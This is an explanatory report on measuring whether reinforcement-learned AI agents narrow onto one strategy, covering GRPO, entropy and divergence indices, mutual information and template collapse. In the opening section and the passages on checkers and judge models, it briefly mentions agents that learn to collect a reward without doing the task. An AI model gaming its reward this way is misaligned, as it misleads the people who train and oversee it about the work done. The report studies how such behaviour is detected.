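# Detecting when an AI agent's behaviour converges on a single strategy

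## Agents, policies and action distributions

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by taking a series of actions, using the result of each to choose the next. Most current agents run on a large language model, and their actions include searching the web, opening a document and executing code. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An agent that used several strategies before training may use only one afterwards. Strategy convergence occurs when most of an agent's probability shifts to a single strategy. The term is neutral, since the agent may have found the best method, lost alternatives that it will need, or settled on a way to collect the score without doing the task. To find out which has happened, people who train and operate agents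 have to start from records of what the agent does.

These terms come from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory course, describes an agent that interacts with an environment step by step. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may be only a partial view of the environment, and takes an action. The environment then changes, and a numerical reward measures how good or bad the new state is. The policy is the rule that determines the agent's action from its observation. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation. A stochastic policy gives each possible action a probability, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s, and the agent picks its action at random according to those probabilities. In practice the policy is a neural network that scores every available action and converts the scores into probabilities.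 The action distribution is this set of probabilities or, for an observer who has only a log, the frequency of each action in the log.

An agent's actions can be defined at different levels of detail. At the finest level, a language model's action is a token (a word or part of a word), and the situation is the prompt plus every token so far. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of its mathematics and coding models in these terms. People who operate agents usually care about larger units, such as which tool the agent called. The distributions over tokens and over these larger units can change separately. For example, an agent can word its search queries in many different ways and still do nothing except search.

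A trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt at a task; OpenAI also calls it an "episode" or "rollout". Its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its steps. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions in an environment that always responds the same way. If it chooses its most likely option with probability 0.9 each time, it will make all ten of those choices in about 35 per cent of attempts. If the probability rises to 0.99, it will do so in about 90 per cent. A small change at each step can therefore produce near-complete convergence over whole attempts.

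Agents rarely repeat a trajectory exactly, so researchers group trajectories into strategies, using a rule for what counts as solving a task in the same way. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, base their rule on the training process. They measure how strongly two attempts are coupled, meaning how much an update that makes one more likely would change the probability of the other. Attempts belong to one strategy if these updates raise their probabilities together and if they respond similarly to updates from all the other attempts examined. This rule does not use the meaning of the attempts, so the researchers compared it with human categories. A second language model labelled correct solutions to mathematics problems by method, and pairs with the same method were far more strongly coupled than other pairs. The comparison covers only correct answers from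 a single model with 7 billion parameters. A monitor that grouped attempts by their sequence of tool calls might well count a different number of strategies.

### The training loop

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of experiments mostly on small models, describes the training loop in six stages. The training software draws a batch of tasks. The current policy produces a group of complete attempts at each task, perhaps eight or sixteen, while the software records the probability of every token. A reward function scores the attempts. The software compares each score with the others in its group, uses the comparison to work out which tokens should become more or less likely, and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The adjusted policy then attempts the next batch.

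This matters for convergence because the agent's current habits determine what it can learn from next. Training cannot reinforce an attempt that the policy never makes. If a policy tries an approach once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of groups of sixteen attempts will not include it, and those groups provide no evidence about whether it would have worked.

The scores can come from people, from a model trained to predict people's preferences, or from a program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program, such as a set of software tests or a checker that compares the answer with a known result. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The reward is often simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, this suits mathematics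 and coding but works only for outputs that a program can check objectively, and even there it usually captures a narrow notion of quality. Checkers also make mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Even a checker that works perfectly may check the wrong thing, a problem Verma discusses over several chapters.

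Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced, is the best-known algorithm for this kind of training. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward the policy should expect on a task, and judges each attempt against the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and judges each attempt against its siblings:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

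If four attempts at one question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The update then makes attempts above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) describes. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the probability of a token, typically to within about 20 per cent of its earlier value. Many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with.

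When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, each advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. According to *RePO* (2025), it also happens more often as the policy's outputs become less diverse, so a converged policy can have too few differences in reward to learn from.

### A research agent with four tools

A hypothetical research agent answers questions with four tools, which let it search the web, read a document, run code, or ask the user for clarification. Its log shows the following shares of tool calls in two periods.

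| Tool | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 40% | 91% |
| Read | 30% | 3% |
| Run code | 20% | 3% |
| Ask the user | 10% | 3% |

The distribution has become far more concentrated, and with a few hundred calls in each period, chance is not a plausible explanation. Several indices, such as entropy, can measure the size of the change. But the observer cannot yet conclude that the agent handles every task the same way, let alone that anything has gone wrong.

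One reason is that shares of calls are a poor guide to what an agent does on each attempt. An agent that makes 33 calls on every task, 30 of them searches and one with each of the other tools, produces the later column almost exactly. So does an agent that makes a single call per task and searches on 91 tasks out of 100. The first agent still uses all four tools on every task, though it may be searching needlessly, while the second has mostly stopped using the other three. Verma reports needless searching in a search agent trained without any reward for efficiency. It issued many more queries than the questions required, often near-copies of one another, and its accuracy did not rise as it searched more.

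Agents with the same success rate can also behave differently. Verma describes two versions of a search agent that were equally accurate. One searched, read the results and answered from them, while the other ignored the search tool and answered from memory. Only the agent that searches has much chance of answering questions about things the model never memorised. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two agents. Tool shares would have, but they would not have shown whether the searching agent used what it found.

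### In training and in use

The meaning of the move from 40 to 91 per cent also depends on the setting. During training, each update alters the weights and so changes the policy itself. The developer can usually read the model's token probabilities directly, and can stop the run, go back to an earlier checkpoint or change the reward.

Once an agent is in use, its weights usually stay fixed until the developer ships a new version. Until then, the same situation gives the same action probabilities, so shifts in behaviour come from changes in the situations. A situation includes the instructions in the prompt, whatever the agent has stored in memory, the available tools and their descriptions, and the user's task. The observed share of an action is the average of π(a | s) over the situations that arise, so it can change when either the policy or the mix of situations changes.

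Suppose search makes up 91 per cent of the research agent's calls on simple look-up questions and 6 per cent on data analysis. If look-up questions account for 40 per cent of all calls and data analysis for the rest, the overall share of search is 0.4 × 91 + 0.6 × 6 = 40 per cent. If users stop sending analysis tasks, the share rises to 91 per cent. An alarm on the overall share would go off even though the policy has not changed. By contrast, a poorly worded tool description or a misleading note in memory can push the agent towards search on every kind of task, which is a real change in behaviour even though the weights are the same.

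How strongly such inputs steer an agent has to be measured. Verma found that rewording a search tool's description, without any training, changed accuracy by about one percentage point. This is one small measurement on one agent, and it covers only accuracy, so the effect on the agent's choice of tools could have been larger or smaller.

### Two meanings of "dominant strategy"

In game theory, a dominant strategy is one that serves a player best whatever the other players do. For example, each prisoner in the prisoner's dilemma gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses. The definition depends only on payoffs, so a strategy can be dominant in this sense even if nobody plays it.

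In work on convergence, "dominant strategy" has a different meaning from the one in game theory. Huang and colleagues use it for the strategy that holds most of the policy's probability, whether or not that strategy is wise. Search makes up 91 per cent of the research agent's tool calls, so it is dominant even if reading documents would have produced better answers. The rest of this report uses the phrase in this sense. Game theorists also use "strategy" itself differently, to mean a complete plan for every situation that might arise, which is closer to what reinforcement learning calls a policy.

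### Why successful learning also narrows behaviour

Reinforcement learning is supposed to make an agent do more of what works, and so less of everything else. Convergence is therefore not always a fault, and measuring it is not enough to tell whether something has gone wrong.

Suppose one strategy solves a type of task 80 per cent of the time and another solves it 70 per cent of the time. A policy that uses the better one with probability p, and the other one otherwise, has an expected success rate of 0.7 + 0.1p, which is highest when p equals 1. Maximising expected reward therefore favours using only the better strategy, even when its advantage is modest. OpenAI states the general result that there is always an optimal policy that selects its action deterministically. This holds when the agent sees the full state of its environment, but some randomness can help when the agent has only a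 partial view or faces an opponent who adapts.

Even where the result holds, it gives a reason to expect an agent's behaviour to narrow within a situation, but not to expect the agent to treat all situations alike. A deterministic policy is entirely predictable on each task, but it can still use every tool across tasks, for example by choosing search for one question and code for the next.

Verma compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. Its first-attempt accuracy rose by about two points, but the proportion of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user will ask once or many times. He et al. raised their 32-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics and coding benchmarks from 57.8 to 72.8 per cent, while taking steps to keep its choices from narrowing too early. In their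 experiments, faster narrowing generally went with worse test results. This correlation across training settings does not establish a level at which narrowing becomes harmful.

Huang and colleagues describe a more severe version, in which accuracy rises and then drops abruptly. They distinguish "benign strategic pruning", in which a model discards approaches it doesn't need, from a contraction that makes distinct ways of reasoning inaccessible. Verma, however, found that low entropy accompanied useful sharpening in one family of runs, and advises interpreting entropy alongside results on held-out tasks.

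## How to measure the concentration of behaviour

To measure how concentrated an agent's behaviour is, an observer sorts the behaviour into categories, counts how much falls into each, and reduces the counts to one number. The arithmetic is simple, but the sorting is harder, and the same behaviour can appear to converge under one set of categories and to grow more varied under another.

### What to count

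During training, tokens take the least computation to count, because the software already has the model's probability for every possible next token. Once an agent is in use, the operator usually has a log of tool calls, and can count either single calls or the whole sequence of calls in an attempt as one unit. Researchers who study mathematical reasoning often group attempts by solution method instead.

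A whole sequence of tool calls represents a strategy better than a single call does, because it keeps the order of the steps. But there are too many possible sequences for a direct count to be useful. With four tools, there are just over a million possible sequences of ten calls. If an operator logs 200 attempts and no two match exactly, a direct count gives 200 equally common strategies, even if the agent followed the same strategy every time. The operator has to merge some sequences, for instance by treating five searches in a row as one search step, and the result depends on the merging rule.

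Solution methods also need a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, give the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 as an example. Two answers that apply the quadratic formula use the same method even if one writes out more of the algebra, while factoring the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 is a different method. Suppose a model's correct answers to such equations change during training as follows (the shares are invented).

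| Type of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, every step written out | 50% | 40% |
| Formula, simplified at once | 0% | 40% |
| Factoring | 50% | 20% |

With these three categories, the model seems to have become more varied. It now gives three types of answer instead of two, and the share of the most common type has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. If the observer merges the two versions of the formula, the share of the most common method rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

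Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, found much the same thing in real training runs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a version of DIVER that rewards variety in the wording of the model's answers. The wording stayed varied, but the average number of distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.52, lower than the 1.79 after training with ordinary GRPO. About 81 per cent of a later rise in wording variety came from pairs of solutions that shared an approach.

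### Labelling solution methods

Automatic measures of text are a poor substitute for labels. Lee and colleagues reworded solutions without changing the approach, then measured the distance between solutions by word overlap and by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). After light rewording, two solutions with the same approach could be further apart than the original pairs with different approaches. This makes some published diversity figures hard to interpret. In *SuS*, Kashirskiy and Makarov (2026) grouped a small model's solutions by embedding and reported an entropy of 1.31 for their training method, against 0.65 for the baseline, but part of that gap could be a difference in wording.

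Final answers are easier to compare than methods. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, group responses that reach the same result. This suits their purpose of sorting training problems by difficulty, but it doesn't separate strategies that lead to the same answer. For the quadratic equation, the formula and factoring give the same roots, so both methods fall into one group.

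Most of the recent work therefore uses a judge model, a language model that reads a set of solutions and sorts them by method. The judge's instructions determine how fine the categories are. Hu and colleagues tell their judge to separate solutions only when the "overarching strategies are completely distinct". In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) ask for groups that reflect low-level as well as high-level reasoning. The same eight attempts might form two groups under one prompt and four under the other, so counts from the two papers are not comparable. A trend within either paper can still be informative because the prompt stays the same.

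Other procedures leave more to the researchers' judgement. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a judge compares solutions two at a time. The judge may match A with B and B with C but not A with C, so someone has to decide how many groups these solutions form. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) starts from automatic clusters of a model's internal states. The researchers read examples from the clusters, merged the clusters that showed the same procedure into seven candidate strategies, and kept the five that passed a further test of behaviour. The model would have appeared more varied if they had merged fewer clusters.

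How much people agree on the labels depends on the material. In Lee and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators judged whether two correct solutions used the same approach, and they agreed on 64 of 80 cases (80 per cent). The judge model matched the final labels on 85 per cent of the cases. It was reliable where the annotators agreed, differing from the final label on only 2 of 64 cases, but close to chance where they disagreed, differing on 10 of 16.

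*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports higher agreement between human coders of competition mathematics, at 93.3 per cent, with a kappa of 0.865. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.) But the researchers first reconciled the coders' provisional labels into a shared list for each problem, then checked whether each coder had marked each item on it. The figure therefore shows that people can recognise a method from a common list, but not that two people would draw up the same list. Agreement was much lower in *Learning How to Cube* (2026), where two experts who sorted 50 reasoning traces by the main heuristic in each had a kappa of only 0.37. A judge model agreed with each expert about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.45 and 0.48.

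A judge also becomes unreliable if training rewards the model for scoring well with it. Lee and colleagues used one judge to reward varied approaches and kept another out of the training. The number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell from 2.03 to 1.66 by the first judge's count, and from 2.30 to 1.43 by the second's. The judge used to measure convergence should therefore have no part in the reward.

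### Indices of concentration

Once the observer has a share p for each category, Shannon entropy summarises how spread out the shares are:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all the categories. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2 it is the bit (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Entropy is zero when one category accounts for all the behaviour. With K categories its maximum is ln K, reached when all shares are equal. The research agent in the previous section moved from shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent to shares of 91, 3, 3 and 3 per cent. The four terms for the earlier period are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 1.28 nats. Entropy in the later period is 0.40 nats.

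Entropy in nats is hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of categories, exp(H), which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. The research agent's effective number of tools fell from 3.6 to 1.5. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) applies the same formula to correct solution methods and divides the result by the value for the untrained model. Across six training algorithms and two model sizes, the trained models kept between 84 and 99.9 per cent of the original effective number.

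Two other common indices are the top share and the Simpson index. The top share is the share of the most frequent category. The Simpson index is the sum of the squared shares, Σp², and equals the probability that two calls drawn at random use the same tool. In some papers, the name refers to 1 minus this sum, so it helps to check which version a paper reports.

| Index | Earlier period | Later period |
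|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1.28 nats | 0.40 nats |
| Effective number | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Top share | 40% | 91% |
| Simpson index | 0.30 | 0.83 |

All four indices agree here because the change is large and simple, but they can disagree when it is not. The top share does not depend on how the remaining calls divide. An agent with shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent has the same top share as one with 40, 40, 20 and 0, although the second agent has abandoned a tool. The effective number is 3.8 for the first agent and 2.9 for the second. The Simpson index depends mostly on the common categories, because squaring makes small shares tiny. Entropy gives more weight to rare categories, but it can still understate a loss that matters. If the research agent in its later state stopped asking the user for clarification and searched instead, its effective number would fall only from 1.5 to 1.3. For some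 tasks, that 3 per cent of calls might be the agent's most important behaviour, so an operator who cares about a particular action should track its share directly.

### Comparison with a baseline period

None of these indices depends on which category has which share. If the research agent's shares were reversed, so that it searched 10 per cent of the time and asked the user 40 per cent of the time, its entropy would still be 1.28 nats. To detect such a change, the observer has to compare the distribution with an earlier one.

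Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence does this. For current shares p and baseline shares q, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the research agent, the later period diverges from the earlier one by 0.59 nats, which is the average evidence that one call from the later period provides for the later distribution over the earlier one. If calls were independent, ten calls from the later period would typically favour the later distribution by a factor of about 350.

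KL divergence depends on which period serves as the baseline, and swapping the two periods raises the figure from 0.59 to 0.86. It also becomes infinite if the agent uses a category that never occurred in the baseline, such as a tool the developer added later. Observers often add a small count to every category to prevent this, but then the result depends on the size of that count.

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It averages the two distributions, computes the KL divergence of each from the average, and takes the mean of the two results. It is the same in either direction and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Its value is 0.16 for the research agent and 0.11 for the reversed shares, whose entropy did not change.

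A divergence shows that behaviour has changed, but not whether it has narrowed. An agent that went from 91 per cent search back to 40 would also score 0.16. The observer therefore needs an entropy or an effective number alongside the divergence. The observer also needs a baseline from before any convergence, because an agent that had already settled on one strategy when the baseline was taken will show no divergence from it. The section on monitoring tools discusses how large a value should trigger an alarm.

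### Entropy of agent logs

Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes applying entropy to the ordinary logs of deployed agents. The method needs no access to the model's weights or token probabilities. A Python package converts each run into a standard list of events and computes several quantities in bits:

- Action entropy measures how evenly the agent's steps divide among types of action, such as planning, searching or answering.
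- Tool entropy is the same calculation over tool calls alone.
- Trajectory entropy treats the complete ordered sequence of steps in a run as one category, so it measures how often the agent takes the same route.

The package also computes outcome entropy, which measures how much results vary across repeated runs. It can optionally compute information gain, which requires explicit probabilities for the agent's hypotheses before and after the agent gathers evidence. Arigbabu suggests comparing trajectory entropy with outcome entropy. An agent whose trajectories vary while its results stay stable is probably adapting to circumstances.

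The paper's data show why an observer needs more than one of these measures. Arigbabu built an agent that writes study plans, implemented it in two software frameworks, and ran it on three requests in each. Every run had an action entropy of 2.322 bits and a tool entropy of 2 bits. These are the highest values possible for five types of step and four tools, reached when each is used equally often. Trajectory entropy was zero, because the log recorded the same five steps in the same order every time. An observer who measured only action entropy would have judged the agent's behaviour as varied as possible and missed this convergence.

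The two frameworks also produced identical entropies, because both implementations passed through the same planning template before the package measured them. Arigbabu acknowledges that the match is not evidence that the systems behave identically. An operator who logs with a coarse template will get low trajectory entropy because of the template itself.

A larger test used 72 synthetic runs, in which four types of agent each attempted six tasks three times. Arigbabu constructed the traces, so the test checks that the formulas respond sensibly to known patterns. For example, trajectory entropy was zero for an agent that answers directly in two fixed steps and 1.89 bits for one that searches and runs code. Three runs of one task can produce at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the second figure must pool runs of different tasks. It therefore mixes variation between attempts at the same task with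 differences between tasks, which an operator would want to separate.

The paper does not validate the measures against failures. All six real runs succeeded, and the success labels in the synthetic set were built into the constructed traces. No experiment tests whether a change in entropy precedes or accompanies a real agent's failure. The evidence supports no more than Arigbabu's modest claim that the measures help to locate where behaviour changed so that a person can inspect the log.

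### Averages over long responses

People who train language models usually watch a different quantity, average token entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position, averaged over the positions in a response and then over responses. In the paper's GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, average token entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and then approached zero. For Verma's search agent, it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

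Entropy figures are low from the start because most tokens are nearly certain given the text before them. *DLER* (2025) examined three reasoning models and found that, in each, a small fraction of tokens had high entropy and the great majority had low entropy. The high-entropy tokens tend to open a new step of reasoning, but an average over the whole response gives them very little weight.

Suppose the research agent writes 400 tokens per turn, one of which names the tool. The other 399 have an average entropy of 0.2 nats. If the entropy at the tool name falls from 1.28 to 0.40 nats, the average for the turn falls from 0.2027 to 0.2005. The agent's choice of tool has narrowed sharply, but the average shown on the training chart has fallen by only about 1 per cent, and slightly more varied phrasing would cancel out that fall.

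Token entropy can also be close to zero when a model still uses more than one strategy. A model that chooses evenly between two methods at one point in a 500-token solution, and is certain of every other token, has an average entropy of just 0.0014 nats. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms, GTPO drove token entropy close to zero early in training, yet the two resulting models kept 84 and 86 per cent of their effective number of correct methods. Those were the lowest figures of any algorithm at either model size, so token entropy was somewhat informative, but judging by it alone would greatly overstate the loss of methods. These results come from one training run per algorithm and model size.

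Adding up the token entropies instead of averaging them gives the entropy of the complete response, but that is no better as a measure of strategy. At 0.070 nats per token, a 500-token response has a total entropy of 35 nats, which corresponds to about 10¹⁵ equally likely texts. Almost all of the difference between those texts is wording. Yu and colleagues separate the two parts for valid correct solutions:

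entropy of solutions = entropy of methods + average entropy of solutions within a method

The equation is exact if each solution belongs to only one method. If a model settles on a standard way of writing out each method, the entropy in the last term falls, but the model keeps all its strategies.

The entropy of a model's responses also depends on its incorrect attempts. If the model succeeds with probability p, the total is the entropy of the success-or-failure outcome, plus p times the entropy of its correct responses, plus (1 − p) times the entropy of its incorrect ones. Entropy can therefore fall because the model has stopped making many different mistakes. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) argues that a method that maximises the variety of whole responses tends to produce more varied errors, because there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right.

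*AlphaDiana* (2026) found that whether high token entropy indicates a wrong answer depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Under a harness called ZeroClaw, wrong attempts had higher entropy than correct ones, but under another, OpenCode, and with no tools, the wrong attempts included many long responses with low entropy. A level of token entropy that indicates trouble in one setup may therefore be normal in another.

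Some researchers have measured entropy at a level between tokens and whole responses. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts "strategic grams", short phrases that signal a planning move, and computes the entropy of their frequency distribution. The paper describes a model whose next token was highly predictable while its planning moves became more diverse. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) computes entropy over final answers, and reports values from 1.6 to 4.9 on mathematics benchmarks alongside token entropies below 0.1. Answer entropy has a drawback for mathematics, because when a problem has one right answer, a high value means that most of the answers are wrong.

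### Sampling error

Entropy computed from a sample is too low on average, because a small sample misses rare categories and exaggerates common ones. For K categories and n independent observations, the shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2n) nats. With four tools, that is 0.005 nats for 300 calls and 0.075 nats for 20 calls. Both are far too small to explain the research agent's fall of 0.88 nats.

The bias matters more for solution methods, since researchers often sample only eight attempts per problem. If a model uses four methods equally often, the shortfall with eight attempts is about 0.19 nats, and the effective number is around 3.3 instead of 4. The Miller-Madow correction adds the missing amount back, but it is only approximate when n is not much larger than K, and K is itself uncertain when some methods have never appeared in the sample. Using the same number of observations in both periods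 is safer. Otherwise an operator who compares a busy month with a quiet day will see entropy fall just because the second sample is smaller.

Divergence estimates are biased upward because two samples from an unchanged agent usually differ a little by chance. If the agent hasn't changed, the expected KL divergence between samples of n and m calls over K tools is roughly (K − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m). For two samples of 20 calls over four tools, this is about 0.15 nats on average.

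All of these formulas assume independent observations, but tool calls are not independent. An agent that searches once is likely to search again on the same task, so 300 calls from ten tasks contain much less information than 300 calls from 300 tasks. To estimate the real uncertainty, an observer can repeatedly draw whole tasks at random from the log, with replacement, and recompute the index each time.

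A plain count of distinct strategies is even more sensitive to sample size. If a model uses one method in 80 per cent of its correct solutions and another in 20 per cent, two correct solutions will contain 1.3 methods on average, and eight will contain 1.8. Training usually raises the number of correct solutions, so the count can rise even when the proportions stay the same. Orney and colleagues counted the methods among whichever attempts were correct, and found that the count began to fall after about 200 steps of GRPO. If accuracy was still rising at that point, the count probably understates the narrowing. Lee and colleagues avoid this by always counting within 16 correct solutions, but their measure leaves out problems that a model rarely solves.

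### Sampling settings and the mix of tasks

The observed shares also depend on how the software draws from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely options. If the choice of tool were a single draw from the research agent's earlier distribution, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the share of search from 40 to 53 per cent and cut the effective number from 3.6 to 2.9. At a temperature of zero, the agent would always search, even though its weights would be the same.

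Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely options whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. A top-p of 0.95 would leave the agent with all four tools, while one of 0.7 would leave only search and reading. Yu and colleagues sampled at 0.95 in training, and Xu and colleagues evaluated their models at 0.7. Anyone comparing two periods or two papers has to check that these settings match.

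Changes in the mix of tasks are harder to rule out, because an operator cannot control what users ask. The best remedy is to run the agent on a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals. Yu and colleagues gave the same 200 problems to the untrained model and again at four points in training. Even with a fixed set, the mix of problems can differ between the groups being compared. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed attempts than in successful ones, but the failures came disproportionately from harder problems. So they repeated the comparison using only problems with at least eight successes and eight failures, which left 40 to 57 problems for each model. Failed attempts still had higher entropy in all 12 comparisons, and in 10 of them the confidence interval excluded equality.

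An operator who has only a log of real use can compute entropy separately for each type of task. In the previous section's mix of look-up questions and data analysis, entropy is 0.40 nats for look-up questions (if the three other tools share the remaining calls equally) and 1.17 nats for analysis. When users stop sending analysis tasks, the overall entropy falls from 1.28 to 0.40 nats, but the entropy for look-up questions stays at 0.40. The average of the two entropies, weighted by each task type's share of the original calls, is 0.86 nats. The remaining 0.42 nats of the original 1.28 is the mutual information between task type and tool choice, which measures how much the agent adapts its actions to the situation.

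## Whether actions still depend on the situation

An agent that divided its calls among four tools in shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent on every kind of task would have the same overall entropy as the research agent, 1.28 nats. But the mutual information between task type and tool choice would be zero, because the type of task would not affect which tool the agent chose.

The two quantities are linked by an identity that holds for any agent:

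H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the situation and Z is what the agent does. H(Z) is the entropy of the agent's behaviour pooled across all situations. The mutual information, I(X; Z), is the part of that entropy explained by the situation. The conditional entropy, H(Z | X), is the rest, which comes from variation between repeated attempts in the same situation.

### Three toy agents

Suppose half of an agent's questions need a web search, the other half need code, and the agent has only those two tools. Three possible agents have the following values, in bits.

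| Agent | H(Z) | I(X; Z) | H(Z \| X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the right tool for each question | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always searches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin every time | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Conditional entropy is zero for both of the first two agents because an observer who knows the question can predict their actions perfectly. If conditional entropy falls to zero during training, the agent may have learned exactly which actions each question requires, or its actions may have stopped depending on the question. Average token entropy can't distinguish these cases either, because the model computes each token's probabilities given the prompt.

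Total entropy distinguishes the agent that always searches from the other two, but it is the same for the agent that picks the right tool and the one that flips a coin. Mutual information is zero for both the agent that always searches and the one that flips a coin. An observer therefore needs two of the three quantities to tell all three agents apart.

Mutual information can be high even when an agent chooses badly. An agent that always picked the wrong tool, running code for look-up questions and searching when it needed code, would score a full bit. A low value is not always a fault either. *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density* points out that if the same action is best everywhere, an agent needs no information about its situation to choose well. The value also depends on the mix of tasks. If 90 per cent of questions needed a search, an agent that always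 picks the right tool would score only 0.47 bits with the same policy. As with entropy, comparisons over time therefore need a fixed set of tasks.

### Template collapse

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) applied the identity to language-model agents that write out their reasoning before each action. X is everything in the model's context at that point, including the instructions and all earlier observations, reasoning and actions. Z is the reasoning the model writes next, excluding the action. Each of the two terms can be high or low, which gives four regimes.

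| | High mutual information | Low mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| High conditional entropy | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Low conditional entropy | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

In template collapse, the model's reasoning varies between attempts at the same task but is much the same across different tasks. For example, an agent playing a puzzle game might write that it will study the board and move carefully towards the target, changing the wording each time but not the plan, whatever the board looks like. The coin-flipper is the closest match among the toy agents. The agent that always picks the right tool falls under compressed reasoning. Wang and colleagues consider this too deterministic, but a later section explains why low conditional entropy can be a sign of competence.

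These regimes describe an agent's reasoning, and its actions can follow a different pattern. An agent could write boilerplate and still choose a suitable move, or write a careful analysis of the board and then make its usual move. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can become formulaic while an agent's outward behaviour remains effective. Testing whether the actions depend on the situation requires using the actions as Z.

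### Matching reasoning to its prompt

Nobody can compute the mutual information between prompts and reasoning exactly, because there are far too many possible texts. Wang and colleagues estimate it by testing how easily the model's reasoning can be traced to the prompt that produced it.

Suppose a training batch contains eight prompts and the model makes 16 attempts at each. The software takes the reasoning from one attempt and computes the probability the model assigns to that text after each of the eight prompts. If the probability is highest for the prompt that produced the text, the attempt counts as a match. The share of matches is the retrieval accuracy. If the reasoning does not depend on the prompt, retrieval accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/P for P prompts, or 12.5 per cent for eight prompts and 1.56 per cent for 64.

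A second measure uses the size of the difference in probability. For each piece of reasoning it is

[log p(Z | its own prompt) − log of the average of p(Z | prompt) over all P prompts] ÷ number of tokens in Z

The software averages this over the batch. The average is close to zero when the reasoning would be equally likely after any of the prompts. Wang and colleagues also divide it by a running estimate of its spread to make the measure steadier during training.

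Both measures depend on which prompts are in the batch. Before it is divided by length, the second measure cannot exceed ln P, or 2.08 nats for eight prompts. Reasoning is also easier to match to its prompt when the prompts differ widely. A model that copied out the details of each puzzle before giving the same generic plan would be easy to match, even though the plan ignored those details.

The method doesn't require a second model, but it does require token probabilities for every combination of reasoning and prompt. With 128 attempts and eight prompts, there are 1,024 combinations per batch. An operator who has only a log of an agent's outputs cannot use the method.

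### What happened in training

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, an openly available language model with 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it for up to 400 rounds, and in each round the model made 16 attempts at each of eight prompts. They compared PPO, GRPO and two variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and repeated some experiments with other models, including one that reads images.

The study used seven types of task. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. In FrozenLake, it crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. In MetaMathQA, it solves mathematics problems, and in Countdown, it finds an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The other three tasks were answering questions with a search tool, shopping on a simulated website and writing programs. Attempts at the two grid games lasted at most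 ten actions, far fewer than many of the tasks people now give to agents require.

When the model trained on every prompt, retrieval accuracy fell early while conditional entropy rose sharply, and task success declined later. Someone tracking only entropy would have had no reason to suspect that behaviour was converging.

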